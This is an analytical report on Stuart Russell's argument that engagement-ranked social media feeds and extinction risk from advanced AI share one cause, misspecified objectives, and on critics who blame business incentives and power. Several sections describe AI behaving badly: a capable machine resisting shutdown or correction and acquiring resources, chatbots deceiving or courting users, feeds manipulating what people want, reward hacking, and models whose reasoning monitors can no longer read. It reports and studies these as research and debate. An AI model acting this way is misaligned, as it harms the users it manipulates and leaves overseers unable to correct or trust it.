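# Social media harms and extinction risk as one problem of misspecified objectives: Stuart Russell's argument and its critics

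## How feeds are ranked, and what a misspecified objective is

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, such as a social media feed. Critics blame these systems for spreading misinformation, radicalising some users and steering teenagers towards harmful videos. Many AI researchers also worry that future AI far more capable than people could escape human control and cause human extinction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and lead author of a standard AI textbook, says both dangers have the same source. Engineers give a machine a quantity to maximise that leaves out much of what people care about, and the machine maximises it anyway. This report calls his view the shared-root claim. Some of Russell's critics attribute the harm to business incentives and corporate power, and others think a harmful feed and an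 uncontrollable machine are different kinds of failure.

Do the harms of social media feeds and the risk of extinction come from the same fault, or does describing them the same way hide differences between them? Has this shared description persuaded AI ethics researchers, who study the harms AI does now and have often distrusted talk of extinction?

### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

Platforms keep much of their ranking software secret, but the basic design is known. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes it, drawing on company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Automated filters first remove posts that break the rules. A fast, rough selection then cuts what may be millions of items to about 500 candidates. For each candidate, a machine-learning model predicts the probability that the user will click, comment,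 share and so on. A formula combines those probabilities into one score, the software sorts the posts by score, and a last pass breaks up runs of similar posts. Engagement means the user activity that the platform measures, such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent.

X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented case because the company has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how posts move through the version released in 2025. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the system gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, and drops any older than 48 hours. A model then predicts 15 kinds of engagement for each remaining post. *Recommended Selves* (2026) points out that because such models learn from past behaviour, what a person sees depends largely on what similar users have already engaged with.

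The score itself is a weighted sum. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the predicted probabilities of each action, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights that the company attaches to them, then

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

In an invented example, post A has a 10% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a comment, while post B has a 6% chance of a click and a 5% chance of a comment.

| | Chance of a click | Chance of a comment | Score on clicks alone | Score with click = 1, comment = 15 |
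|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 |
| Post B | 6% | 5% | 0.06 | 0.06 + 0.75 = 0.81 |

If only clicks count, post A ranks first. If a comment counts as much as 15 clicks, post B ranks well ahead. The two tie at 0.11 when a comment counts as much as one click, and any higher weight puts B first. The predictions are the same in each case, so the order changes only because the company changed the weight. Li and Gao (2026) make the same distinction about X's system in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, where they treat predicting reactions as forecasting and deciding what each reaction is worth as a judgment by the platform.

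Weights can also be negative. Suppose the platform gives a user's report of abuse a weight of −200, and the model predicts a 0.3% chance that post B will draw one. B's score falls by 0.6 to 0.21, and A ranks first again.

According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report on the code X released in August 2026, a like then carried a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234. Some readers concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. X's developers added a note the next day to correct them. They explained that each weight is multiplied by the probability that the viewer will take that action, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would barely affect the ranking without a huge weight.

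Any list of X's ranking weights needs a date because the weights change. Li and Gao report that the 2023 release gave a reply a weight of 13.5. In the 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found 30 weights that all defaulted to zero, with the working values held elsewhere, so outsiders could see which reactions X predicted but not which ones it rewarded. New weights don't always change the ranking much. When Li and Gao ran X's 2026 weights through their simulation of the older system, the order of posts barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995 between the new order and the old.

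Saying that a feed "maximises engagement" is therefore shorthand. Thorburn and colleagues stress that no real platform ranks on engagement alone. The formulas also include, for example, terms that lower the ranking of likely clickbait or low-quality news. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account that posted it, unless the company overrides that default. But engagement terms are the core of the formula for every major social media and news recommender with enough published information to check.

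### What the platform measures, what the company wants, what people want

An objective is the quantity that a system is built or trained to maximise. A feed has objectives at two levels. Engineers train the prediction model for accuracy, and the software ranks posts by a score. The score is the objective that matters in this debate, because a perfectly accurate model would do no harm if its predictions were never used.

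That score is based on measurements, which are easy to confuse with the things they stand in for. A platform can log clicks and minutes spent. The company that runs it wants revenue, so it needs people to keep coming back and seeing advertisements. Users want something different, perhaps news of their friends or an hour's amusement they won't regret, and society has a stake in whether what they read is true.

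*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a new ranking model that now serves most of LinkedIn's feed. It reports that the model's users spent 2.10% more time and made 3.52% more likes, comments or reshares. Those gains may well track something members value, but they don't establish it. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) explains that a person may reply to a post out of anger, click on it merely to find out what it is, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. Engagement is still evidence of value, though some kinds, such as likes, are better evidence than others, such as clicks.

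Passive signals, such as how long a user pauses over a post, are the most doubtful. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the fact that the 2023 formula apparently did not predict pauses, because ranking on them favours trash that people cannot help staring at. By August 2026, X's model was also predicting long viewing, according to Antipov's list of its outputs.

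A misspecified objective leaves out or misstates something people care about, so that maximising it does harm. Whether an objective is misspecified therefore depends on which people are considered. Suppose a feed is ranked to maximise comments, and a post draws them from furious strangers. The company sells more advertising, but the people in the thread come away worse off. The objective is misspecified for the users even though it works well for the company. It can fail the company too, if users tire of the fury and leave. A misaligned AI is an AI system whose behaviour pursues ends that differ from what people want, so whether the term applies also depends on which people are meant.

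A feed's ranking metric can diverge from the value it is meant to capture without anyone intending it. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes how platforms have tried to build human values into ranking. Staff name an outcome they want, turn it into a concept, find a metric for the concept, and adjust the ranking to raise the metric. Part of the original aim can be lost at every step. "Good conversation" becomes "discussion", and discussion becomes a count of comments, which doesn't distinguish a good argument from a brawl. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) draws on its practitioner authors' experience to show that people working in teams make each of these choices, so even a purely technical description of a feed includes decisions made within a company.

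### The standard model and the King Midas problem

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model", in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine does whatever best achieves it. A thermostat fits this model in a small way, as do a chess program and a feed that ranks by a weighted sum.

The method suffers from the King Midas problem. In the Greek legend, Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food and drink turn to gold too. His wish is granted as worded, but the wording left out nearly everything he needed. Russell gives a modern version in an interview, the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?*. A very capable machine asked to reverse the acidification of the oceans might find an efficient chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. If the objective also protects the oxygen, the reaction poisons the fish, and if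 it protects the fish too, the seaweed is still unprotected. Russell argues that no one can list everything that needs protecting, and that a machine certain of its objective has no reason to stop and ask.

A machine of any ability can have a misspecified objective, but the damage it can do depends on how capable it is of pursuing that objective. A thermostat with an incomplete objective does limited damage. Russell's fear of extinction comes from combining an incomplete objective with great capability.

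In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal other than the intended one even though its training objective was correct. From outside, this can look the same as a misspecified objective, but rewriting the objective would not help. For example, a game-playing program that earns points for reaching a coin may learn only to run right if the coin always sits at the right-hand end of the level during training. If the coin is then moved, the program runs past it.

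### Short and long horizons

A short-horizon system maximises the next response, while a long-horizon system maximises the total over many future responses. The difference matters most when a post can change the person who reads it. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a click now and leaves the user's tastes unchanged, with a 10% chance of a click on each of the next 100 visits. Post C has only a 6% chance now, but it changes the user's tastes slightly, so that each of those later visits has a 12% chance. A short-horizon system shows A because it is more likely to get a click now. A long-horizon system shows C because its expected total is 12.06 clicks, compared with 10.10 for A. A change like this in what someone wants, caused by what the system shows them, is called a preference shift.

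A short-horizon system can change people too, as newspapers and television do, but its objective doesn't reward it for doing so. X's weighted sum is short-horizon in form, since it scores each post by the predicted response to that post. Thorburn and colleagues report that some companies let an algorithm choose the weights to raise a single overriding metric, such as retention (whether users come back). Each prediction still concerns the next response, but the weights are chosen to improve a longer-term result, so these systems have features of both kinds. Russell's account of social media, in which feeds get clicks by changing their users, relies on the long-horizon kind.

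### CHAI and the two research communities

The Center for Human-Compatible AI, or CHAI, is a research centre at Berkeley that Russell founded in 2016 and directs. Its researchers are trying to replace the standard model with machines that start out unsure what people want, learn about it from what people do, and defer to them in the meantime. Quanta Magazine describes one of the Berkeley group's results, the off-switch game. A robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman named Harriet. It estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10. If it asks first, Harriet can reject a bad booking, and the average rises above 10 (to 18, if every value in the range is equally likely). Russell and his collaborators proved that, in general, a robot with any doubt about what Harriet would decide does better to leave the decision to her. The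 argument requires Harriet to know what she wants, which is a problem when applying it to feeds, because they may be changing what their users want. CHAI also works on feeds directly, and published the guide by Thorburn and colleagues on its site.

CHAI belongs to the AI safety community, which focuses on keeping increasingly capable AI under control and reducing risks such as human extinction. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller trace this community to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a superintelligent machine could end humanity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned that worry into engineering questions, including how to stop a system from causing side effects or scoring well without doing what its designers meant, and how people can supervise work too large or too hard for them to check. Much of the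 field now tests models for deception or studies their inner workings.

The AI ethics community centres on present harms, fairness, accountability and power. Its researchers measure bias in data and models, ask who should be legally responsible when an automated decision hurts someone, and press for regulation and for the people a system affects to have a say in its design. They draw on critical theory and the social study of technology as much as on computer science. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often trace a failure to a misspecified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to a whole system of technology and institutions that perpetuates old inequalities. Faced with a feed full of abuse, safety researchers would tend to ask what the ranking formula left out, while ethics researchers would want to know who wrote the formula, who earns money from it and who is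 harmed by it.

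## The case for one problem, as Russell and his colleagues make it

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, links social media to the loss of human control. Russell named the King Midas problem as the most obvious way for the standard model to fail, and called recommender systems "an early example". He wrote that they learn to manipulate people and polarise societies while maximising clicks or engagement. These algorithms are very simple, he wrote, but more intelligent systems could prevent human interference, acquire resources and deceive people about their intentions, "all in the service of a given objective".

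### What Russell has claimed since 2019

Russell set out the argument at length in his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, and adapted a chapter of it that year for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The adapted essay, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, states as fact that social media algorithms raise click-through "by manipulating human preferences" and that the consequences for democracy have been disastrous. Only one sentence of the essay is about social media feeds, as a sign that the trouble has already begun, and the rest is about superintelligent machines.

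In a 2020 podcast interview with Russell, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, the host summarised the book's account of how the manipulation works. A recommender designed to maximise viewing time can either find videos that suit the user's current tastes or change those tastes. People with strong and distinctive political opinions are easier to predict, so videos that build up such opinions make later recommendations more successful. The host added that nobody can be sure how much damage this has done.

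Russell was more careful in 2022. When a podcast interviewer for the World Economic Forum asked how AI drives polarisation, he replied that outsiders don't know, because the companies keep the records of trillions of user actions a week to themselves. He said that even Facebook's oversight board could not see them. He called the data that researchers had managed to analyse "suggestive" but "not conclusive". He then said that the algorithms had learnt to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we built". The Forum's edited transcript keeps the remarks about hidden data and mathematical models but omits "suggestive" and "not conclusive".

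Russell's Senate testimony makes the case against recommenders cautiously in one place and confidently in another. In a list of present risks, he wrote that theory and simulations "suggest" that recommenders make their users more predictable through a long process of behaviour change, citing a simulation study he co-authored. On polarisation, he appealed to common sense, reasoning that people with extreme views are more predictable, so one would expect more of them. He also told the senators that the companies' secrecy prevented the large experiments that could test these ideas. Yet the King Midas passage, several pages later, states manipulation and polarisation as facts, so someone who reads only that passage will mistake a hypothesis for a finding.

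In October 2026, OpenAI had just scrapped a much more capable system, a model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information for *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian report on that interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he regrets a term he first used in 2014, which the report renders as "alignment of goals". People had taken it to mean that the only solution was a machine that knows exactly what we want and matches it perfectly, which he called unattainable. He also thought it was a mistake to imagine that engineers could align a system once and then leave it to run. The report retells the Midas story but does not mention social media.

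Russell's diagnosis that fixed objectives are the problem has hardly changed in seven years, but his confidence about what social media feeds do to their users has varied from one statement to the next. His regret over "alignment" is consistent with his earlier position, because since 2019 he has proposed a machine that never assumes it has the right objective.

### The argument as a series of premises

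Russell's statements add up to an argument with six premises.

1. A feed maximises a fixed proxy, measured engagement, in place of what people want.
2. That proxy leaves out things people care about, such as whether a post is true.
3. A system that maximises an incomplete proxy hard enough will sacrifice whatever the proxy leaves out.
4. Feeds already do harm in this way, partly by changing their users.
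5. Engineers are building more capable systems on the same standard model, so those systems will have incomplete objectives too.
6. More capable systems will pursue their objectives more effectively, and will also resist correction.

If all this is right, a sufficiently capable machine could destroy something people need to survive, and they would be unable to stop it.

The objective in premise 1 is "fixed" only for the software. A company's engineers can revise its feed's formula, as X's have done. According to premise 6, people will lose this ability to revise the objective when they face a much more capable machine.

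Premise 4 is the only one that experiments on today's feeds could refute, and the conclusion about extinction doesn't need it. If feeds changed nobody's views, an incomplete objective could still be fatal in a machine that resisted correction. If premise 4 holds, feeds are a real example of competent engineers at large companies putting an incomplete objective into a product that billions of people use, and leaving it there after the harm became known. Even if feeds do everything Russell says, the extinction argument could still fail because future systems are built differently or remain easy to correct.

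Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, complicate premise 5 because they may acquire bad goals in a second way, which Russell described in his 2023 testimony. He called their situation worse than that of feeds, because nobody knows what their objectives are. Developers first train them to imitate human writing. People write to persuade, to sell or to win someone's love, so a model that imitates them may pick up those goals. His example was "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which spent pages declaring its love for the journalist Kevin Roose and urging him to leave his wife. No engineer had asked for that, even through a badly written objective. Imitation could itself be called a misspecified objective, since nobody wants a chatbot that courts its users, but adding a forgotten item to the objective, as one might add oxygen for the ocean machine, would not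 remove a goal learned from the training text.

### Why a capable machine would resist correction

Many AI researchers answer worries about premise 6 by saying that people can always switch the machine off. In the Spectrum essay, Russell replied that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. It would do so because it could not achieve the objective people gave it if they switched it off, even if it had no wish to live. He compared relying on the off switch to beating AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, "just by putting stones on the right squares".

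Russell was answering sceptics including Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who held that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless engineers built one in. The psychologist Steven Pinker thought the danger came from giving machines particular kinds of goals, which designers could leave out. Russell replied to both that staying switched on and acquiring resources are useful steps towards almost any goal, so a capable planner will pursue them without being programmed to.

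The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a different objection. He argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its task would have to understand the problems it was causing for people. Russell accepted that it might well understand them, but said it would have no reason to avoid causing them if its designers had left them out of the objective. He relied on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In Russell's illustration, a self-driving car that becomes a better driver doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

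A feed can't resist anyone, because it can only choose among posts and no ordering of posts disables a switch. Russell therefore says that the companies, not the software, protect today's recommenders. The range of actions open to a system matters a great deal. In the 2026 interview, as InternetUA reports it, he said that the standard model worked well enough in the laboratory, where a robot might be able only to go to the lift, greet a visitor and bring the visitor back. Its designers could foresee most of what might go wrong. They can't do so for a system with many more possible actions in the outside world. The testimony lists some actions that were already available in 2023: sending email, posting on social media, buying goods and services such as DNA synthesis, and hiring people.

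So the feed is good evidence for the early premises at most. The test results that led OpenAI to scrap a deceptive model are more relevant to premise 6.

### "The better the AI, the worse the outcome"

Russell told the World Economic Forum podcast that one consequence of his view feels like a paradox: "the better the AI, the worse the outcome." Today's feed algorithm selects the next item based on a history of perhaps the last thousand items shown and whether the user clicked on them, without representing the user as a person. A future system with a good model of human psychology could find and exploit each user's weaknesses much more effectively.

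Suppose a feed can produce engagement *e* and wellbeing *w*, which share a budget of 10, so that *e* + *w* can't exceed 10. The budget might stand for the user's attention. The feed's true value to its users is √*e* + √*w*, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The company rewards the system for *e* alone.

| Engagement *e* | Wellbeing *w* | True value √*e* + √*w* |
|---|---|---|
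| 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At the start the feed uses only 4 units of the budget, so the system can raise engagement without reducing wellbeing, and users gain. At (8, 2) the budget runs out, and every additional unit of engagement takes away a unit of wellbeing. Because engagement is already plentiful at that point, more of it adds only about 0.18 of value per unit, while the lost wellbeing was worth about 0.35 per unit, so true value falls while the measured objective keeps rising.

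The best available mix is (5, 5), worth 4.47, but the system never reaches it. Users still end up better off, at 3.16 compared with 2.83 at the start. Russell's saying is therefore true only beyond the peak at (8, 2). Before that, a better optimiser is better for everyone, and a company that checked on its users would find them happier than before.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Two researchers at CHAI have proved a general result of this kind. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a human who can change the world only through a robot. Their assumptions are these:

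- The human cares about *L* attributes of the world. True utility *U* is continuous and rises whenever any one of them rises.
- Resources are limited. A constraint function *C* also rises with every attribute, and only states with *C* ≤ 0 are possible. Once the limit binds, more of one thing means less of another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't go.
- The robot's reward depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. It keeps improving that reward until it reaches the highest possible level, or without end if there is no highest level.

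They first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could still trade some of it for a rewarded attribute, so it would not have settled. This is why wellbeing ends at zero in the small example.

The main theorem gives two conditions under which the robot's work will eventually reduce the human's utility to a given level or below, however low that level is. First, the set of possible states that are at least that good must be compact, which means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one unrewarded attribute must have a low enough minimum value. The compactness condition is also necessary. Without it, the robot can maximise some incomplete reward while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

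In the square-root example, value falls from a peak, but the loss is limited because wellbeing can't go below zero. The loss can be unlimited if true value is √*e* + *w* and *w* can become negative, representing misery. The constraint is still *e* + *w* ≤ 10, and the value at (10, 0) is still 3.16. But the system can now go on to (25, −15), where the value is −10, and to (100, −90), where it is −80. The final result gets worse the further *w* is allowed to fall.

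Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a utility of 20. Since revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing extremely hard, the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. That reward is highest with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. The feed starts out chronological or random, with plenty of diversity and wellbeing. As the recommender optimizes the reward, utility rises at first, levels off and then drops below where it began. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers reward.

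Objectives can also go badly wrong without leaving anything out. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach the goal people want by way of an intermediate state, and the designers mistakenly give it a small reward for being in that state. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, but afterwards the agent must spend a very long time in an unrewarding state, so an agent that maximises its average reward stays at the intermediate state. Clicks can be seen in a similar way, since people mostly click to find something worth reading, but a system rewarded for clicks gets its reward whether or not they find it.

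### How far the theorem reaches real feeds

The theorem supports premise 3, that maximising an objective hard enough sacrifices what it omits. It can't establish that any actual feed has reached the point where further optimisation makes its users worse off. The robot in the model pursues its reward to the limit, whereas a feed ranks a limited stock of posts made by other people, for users who can close the app. Checking whether a given feed has reached that point would require measuring its users' wellbeing, and the paper has no data.

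The theorem doesn't support the manipulation claim in premise 4 either, because the human's utility function stays the same throughout the model, while Russell objects that feeds change what people want. The model also has a single human who both chooses the reward and lives with the result, but on a platform, the company chooses the reward and its users live with the result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list uncertain preferences, limited human rationality and combining many people's preferences as topics for later work.

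The NeurIPS referees for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) found the mathematics sound but questioned how widely it applied. One said in the published reviews that the result depended heavily on its strict-increase assumptions. This referee's paraphrase makes the main theorem sound close to a truism: moving arbitrarily far avoids arbitrary loss only if it is possible to move arbitrarily far without such loss. Another referee credited the paper with formalising Russell's long-standing informal claim that a system whose objective covers only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. I think both descriptions are fair.

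 A simple result can still be useful when it states exactly which conditions make an incomplete objective disastrous.

A third referee rejected the whole set-up because it assumes a general-purpose agent, and no such system existed. That complaint was stronger in 2020 than it is now. The referee did raise the paper's score after the researchers offered to reframe the work around a near-term problem. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer was still concerned about the paper's relevance to current real-world settings, but judged that its technical contribution outweighed this concern.

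The paper also proposes remedies. In one, people reward whichever attributes matter most at the margin, watch what happens, and change the reward before the system has gone far. In the square-root example, people who saw the feed reach (8, 2) could start rewarding wellbeing instead, and stop the system when it got to (5, 5).

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such a process improves matters under certain conditions. The system must not waste resources, must change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not obstruct changes to its reward. People also have to know which attributes matter most. A NeurIPS referee objected that anyone who knew this would need to know the true utility function, and could simply have given it to the machine.

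The same mathematics applies to feeds and superintelligent machines, but they differ on these conditions, so it implies different prospects of recovery for each. A company can change its ranking weights without the feed obstructing it, so it can halt the losses from a bad formula if it notices them and wants to. By premise 6, a very capable machine would act fast and would protect its objective from revision.

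The other remedy is to make the robot leave every unrewarded attribute as it found it. A referee pointed out that if the height of a growing tree were one of those attributes, the robot would have to keep cutting the tree back.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell would go further than revising the objective from time to time. He proposes machines that start out unsure what people want, an approach CHAI works on. He told the World Economic Forum that the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and that its evidence about them is everything people do or refrain from doing. By preferences he means a person's ranking of all possible futures. Nobody could write down most of this ranking, and people don't know some of it themselves. For example, Russell can't say whether he would like a future full of durian fruit, because he has never tried one.

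In Russell's account, safety depends mostly on the machine being uncertain about its objective. He told 80,000 Hours that many systems trained by trial and reward contain no representation of their objective. The reward shapes them during training, but the finished system has no way to detect that the objective was wrong. An uncertain machine has a reason to ask. Russell compares it to a person sent to fetch coffee in an expensive Paris hotel, who finds that it costs 13 euros and comes back to check. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning.

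Russell's group expresses the idea as an "assistance game", a mathematical problem in which a person and a machine act together but only the person knows the goal. The machine learns the goal by interpreting the person's behaviour, as people do with each other. For example, someone who withdraws money from a cash machine probably wants the money, but if she steps back and does it again while being filmed, she is probably playing a part.

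When the podcast's co-host asked whether this could help with social media, Russell said it applied everywhere. A feed built this way would treat a click as evidence about what the user wants, not as the thing to maximise. In a footnote to the testimony, however, Russell wrote that the technology of assistance games was far from developed enough for regulators to require it.

He then told the World Economic Forum that social media is "probably the hardest problem" for this approach, because feeds change preferences. A machine that aims to satisfy people's preferences can succeed by replacing them with preferences that are already satisfied. Asking the user doesn't settle the matter, because the feed may already have changed the user's views. Russell imagined someone whom a feed had turned into a neo-fascist, who believes his new views are right and his old ones were deluded, and who doesn't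 resent the feed. Russell said there was no good answer to whether the machine should serve the person as he was or as he is now.

Russell's early example of the fault is also the system his remedy handles worst, which is awkward for the shared-root claim. If a machine asked permission before using up the oxygen in the atmosphere, people would know what to reply, because hardly anyone's wish to breathe depends on what the machine has shown them. But what a feed shows people partly shapes the evidence about what they want.

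Designers also cannot simply forbid a feed to change anyone. Russell noted that reading the *Financial Times* changes a reader's preferences, as do university and foreign travel, which most people regard as good for them. Joining a cult changes people too. He suggested that platforms begin by asking what their users care about and what kind of people they want to become, but he had no rule for separating good changes from bad ones and said computer scientists would need moral philosophers' help to find one.

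## The case that the root is business incentives and power

Russell proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want. For a social media feed, the company that runs the feed would have to build such a machine, and Russell's critics doubt that it would want to, because it earns more when people stay longer.

They also object to the word "misspecified", which suggests that the designers asked for something other than what they wanted, as Midas did. But a feed that maximises engagement does what a company that sells advertising wants. The company chose that objective and profited from it, while its users suffered much of the harm. These critics think that calling the objective a mistake hides this.

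The two diagnoses lead to different predictions about what a company will do when it learns its feed is doing harm. It should welcome a better formula if the formula is at fault, but it will turn down any change that costs it money if the fault is in what it gets paid for.

### Accidents, and harms that a company expects

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) criticize the 2016 paper that set much of AI safety's engineering agenda. That paper was about accidents, which it defined as cases where a designer had a certain objective in mind but the system produced "harmful and unexpected results". Raji and Dobbe object that this definition assumes a well-meaning designer. It leaves out harms that a company foresees and accepts because they fall on someone else.

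They test the 2016 categories on real failures. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. News reports focused on the software's failure to identify a pedestrian outside a crossing. But Uber was testing an unfinished system on public roads and should have expected failures, and the human operator who was supposed to catch them was looking at a phone. Managers could review how operators behaved, but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash two years earlier, the driver could have overridden the autopilot at any time, but he had come to rely on it too heavily and wasn't ready to act. In both cases a person could have intervened, but the company hadn't made sure that they would.

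The case closest to social media is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. The contest exposed subscribers' private viewing records, and Netflix cancelled it after subscribers sued. US law protects video records unusually well, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have cancelled the contest without that law. They contrast this with screen addiction among young people, which at the time carried less legal risk and had done little to change companies' decisions. They argue more generally that whoever controls a system can set its priorities, sometimes knowingly against the interests of people with less influence.

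None of these cases shows a company keeping an engagement formula that it knew was harmful. The Netflix harm came from exposing data, and would have been the same whatever the recommender maximised. Another of the paper's examples, IBM's Watson cancer adviser, fits Russell's diagnosis rather well. A Texas hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented it from using patient records, so its developers relied on official guidelines and journal articles instead. The resulting advice was often too general to help, and the programme closed before any doctor trusted it with a real patient. This was a problem of specification, because the guidelines and articles failed to capture what mattered. So the paper supports the fairly modest conclusion that bad specification is only one of the ways AI systems do harm, and that an account which considers only the designer's intentions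 will miss others.

### Who decides what a feed is for

A more direct challenge to Russell came partly from inside his own centre, CHAI. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) quotes his three principles for beneficial machines and calls them inadequate for some systems. The paper lists Thomas Krendl Gilbert's affiliation as CHAI. Roel Dobbe also co-wrote the paper on accidents.

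Russell's machine is supposed to observe people's behaviour and learn what they want. Dobbe and colleagues reply that there may be nothing definite to learn. They separate normative uncertainty, where a right answer exists and the machine hasn't found it yet, from normative indeterminacy, where people have not agreed on a standard. They illustrate the difference with the old puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. Someone who believes that an exact number exists will look for it, while someone who thinks that "heap" has no exact boundary will say that people have to choose one because they can't discover it by studying sand.

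Suppose a platform has to decide how much political argument to show the residents of a town. Some of them enjoy arguing in public, and others have stopped posting because of the abuse. Even if the platform could predict perfectly what each resident will click on, it still wouldn't know how much one person's peace of mind should count against another person's audience. Dobbe and colleagues call this a hard choice, the philosopher Ruth Chang's term for a choice between options that differ in kind and matter about equally, with neither simply better. They argue that when such a choice affects many people, and some have more power than others, making it is a political act even if an engineer does it by setting a numerical weight.

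Russell's off-switch game avoids this difficulty because it has only one human, Harriet. A platform has billions of users who want different things, and its owners want something different from the users. Dobbe and colleagues also point out that learning from behaviour works badly when the behaviour is hard to observe, or when people have reason to fear surveillance or manipulation. Russell agrees about manipulation, which is why he finds social media so difficult. But he looks for a better theory of preferences that change, while Dobbe and colleagues want the people affected to have a say in what the system is for.

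The paper describes two ways for users to have that say. They can leave, which it calls exit, or object in a way that might change the system, which it calls voice. Voice matters more because the large platforms have become difficult to leave. Developers should invite dissent at every stage, treat it as evidence that the specification is wrong, and keep open the option of not building the system at all.

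This advice seems weakest when it conflicts with profit, which is also where the incentive argument is strongest. A developer may listen carefully to users and then find that giving them what they want would cost the company money. The paper calls for solidarity and stewardship from developers but doesn't advocate any particular law. It explains why a company shouldn't make hard choices alone, but a profitable company that prefers to make them alone could continue to do so.

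### Moving misalignment from the machine to the economy

Two essays from the autumn of 2026 apply the AI safety term "misalignment" to the economy. In *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People*, Rosenstein (2026), one of the engineers who created Facebook's "like" button, says he hoped it would help friends connect. He says it became a way to capture attention and encourage unhealthy comparisons because "addiction is more profitable than connection", and he calls the cause economic misalignment.

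Rosenstein accepts that technical alignment is critical. His example of a technical failure is an AI that floods a house with bleach when asked to clean it. But he argues that people will tell even an obedient AI to do whatever the economy rewards. In his view, corporations have been "reward hacking" for more than a century. AI researchers use that phrase for a system that scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and Rosenstein applies it to companies that raise revenue at the expense of the communities around them. His examples include American health care, which pays for treatment far more readily than for prevention, and shops that sell sweets in neighbourhoods with no fresh fruit.

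He wants the public to decide what the economy should reward, through participatory budgets, community land trusts, public banks and worker-owned companies. He founded a non-profit, One Project, to promote such schemes, which by its count already operate in more than 11,000 communities. Its examples include residents allocating city money and managing land, but not yet a public assembly setting the objective of a product used in many countries.

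The media scholar Nick Couldry goes further in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026). Unlike many critics of the technology industry, he takes the fear of extinction seriously. He begins with two people who resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic because they thought their employers were neglecting risks to human survival, and he says such fears "were not hype". He then turns to a September 2026 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who reported that reading models' written reasoning, one of the ways OpenAI had been checking them, was becoming less reliable. Pachocki also discussed AI systems that improve themselves. He proposed that companies pace this work but did not call for a halt, because he considered the work the only way to stay at the frontier.

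Couldry sees that reasoning as a symptom of capitalism. He argues that a deep conflict with human life is inevitable when companies develop extremely powerful computing almost entirely for profit, national competition and efficiency. Like Russell, he believes that present harms and the danger of extinction have one root, though Russell identifies it as the fixed objective.

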